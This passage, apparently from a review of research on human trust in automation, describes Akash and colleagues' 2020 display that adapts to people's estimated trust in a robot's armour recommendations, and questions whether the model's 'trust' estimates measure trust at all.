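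Real ratings would be much less tidy. Many people round their answers or leave them unchanged for long periods, and Guo and Yang's model was typically off by about seven points in 100, more than either operator's trust changes in a week. A supervisor would need a longer series or a larger change to be confident of the trend. Even without that confidence, the supervisor could show both operators the controller's separate success rates for steady flow and surges. This would correct either mistake, and it could take little effort and do no harm even if the forecast was wrong.

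### A display that adapts to estimated trust

Automation could also respond to changes in trust. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that continually estimates people's trust and workload and adjusts how much information it shows them. They considered constant questioning impractical, so the system estimates trust from whether people follow its advice and workload from how long they take to respond.

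Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, any of which might contain gunmen, and tried to finish quickly. Searching in light armour took three seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if they met gunmen, while searching in heavy armour always took seven seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Gunmen were present half the time, and the robot was right 70% of the time, though participants didn't know this.

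The robot could present its advice in three ways. The simplest display gave only its finding and recommendation. The second added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected. The third also included seven thermal images, so people could look for gunmen themselves.

Akash and colleagues first fitted their model to data from 196 people who used each display for a whole mission. The model treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. It estimates how likely each display is to change them, given the robot's latest recommendation and whether its previous one was right. The system then chooses the display that should best balance good decisions and quick responses.

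The researchers tried three versions of this balance. The version that gave decisions and speed equal weight never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. The two versions that put more weight on decisions showed the images when estimated trust was very high, to stop people from following bad advice without checking it.

In tests with 100 and 97 new participants, all three adaptive versions fell between the simplest and fullest fixed displays on decision quality and response time. Always showing the fullest display led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. One adaptive version led to better decisions but slower responses than always showing the middle display.

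The adaptive system therefore lets designers choose a compromise between speed and good decisions. The tests don't establish that its estimates of trust made the compromise work. A system that switched at random between the simplest and fullest displays would probably also have produced results between those of the two displays, but the researchers did not test one.

The estimates may not have measured trust in the usual sense either. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the robot's advice 97.9% of the time and people with low trust rejected it 99.7% of the time, so "trust" meant almost the same thing as following advice. People could also have good reasons to reject the advice even if they understood the robot perfectly. When the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance that some were present. Light armour would then take nine seconds on average, including the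 penalties, and heavy armour seven. A participant who had only the simplest display and worked this out would have rejected every recommendation of light armour, and the system would have treated each refusal as a sign of low trust.
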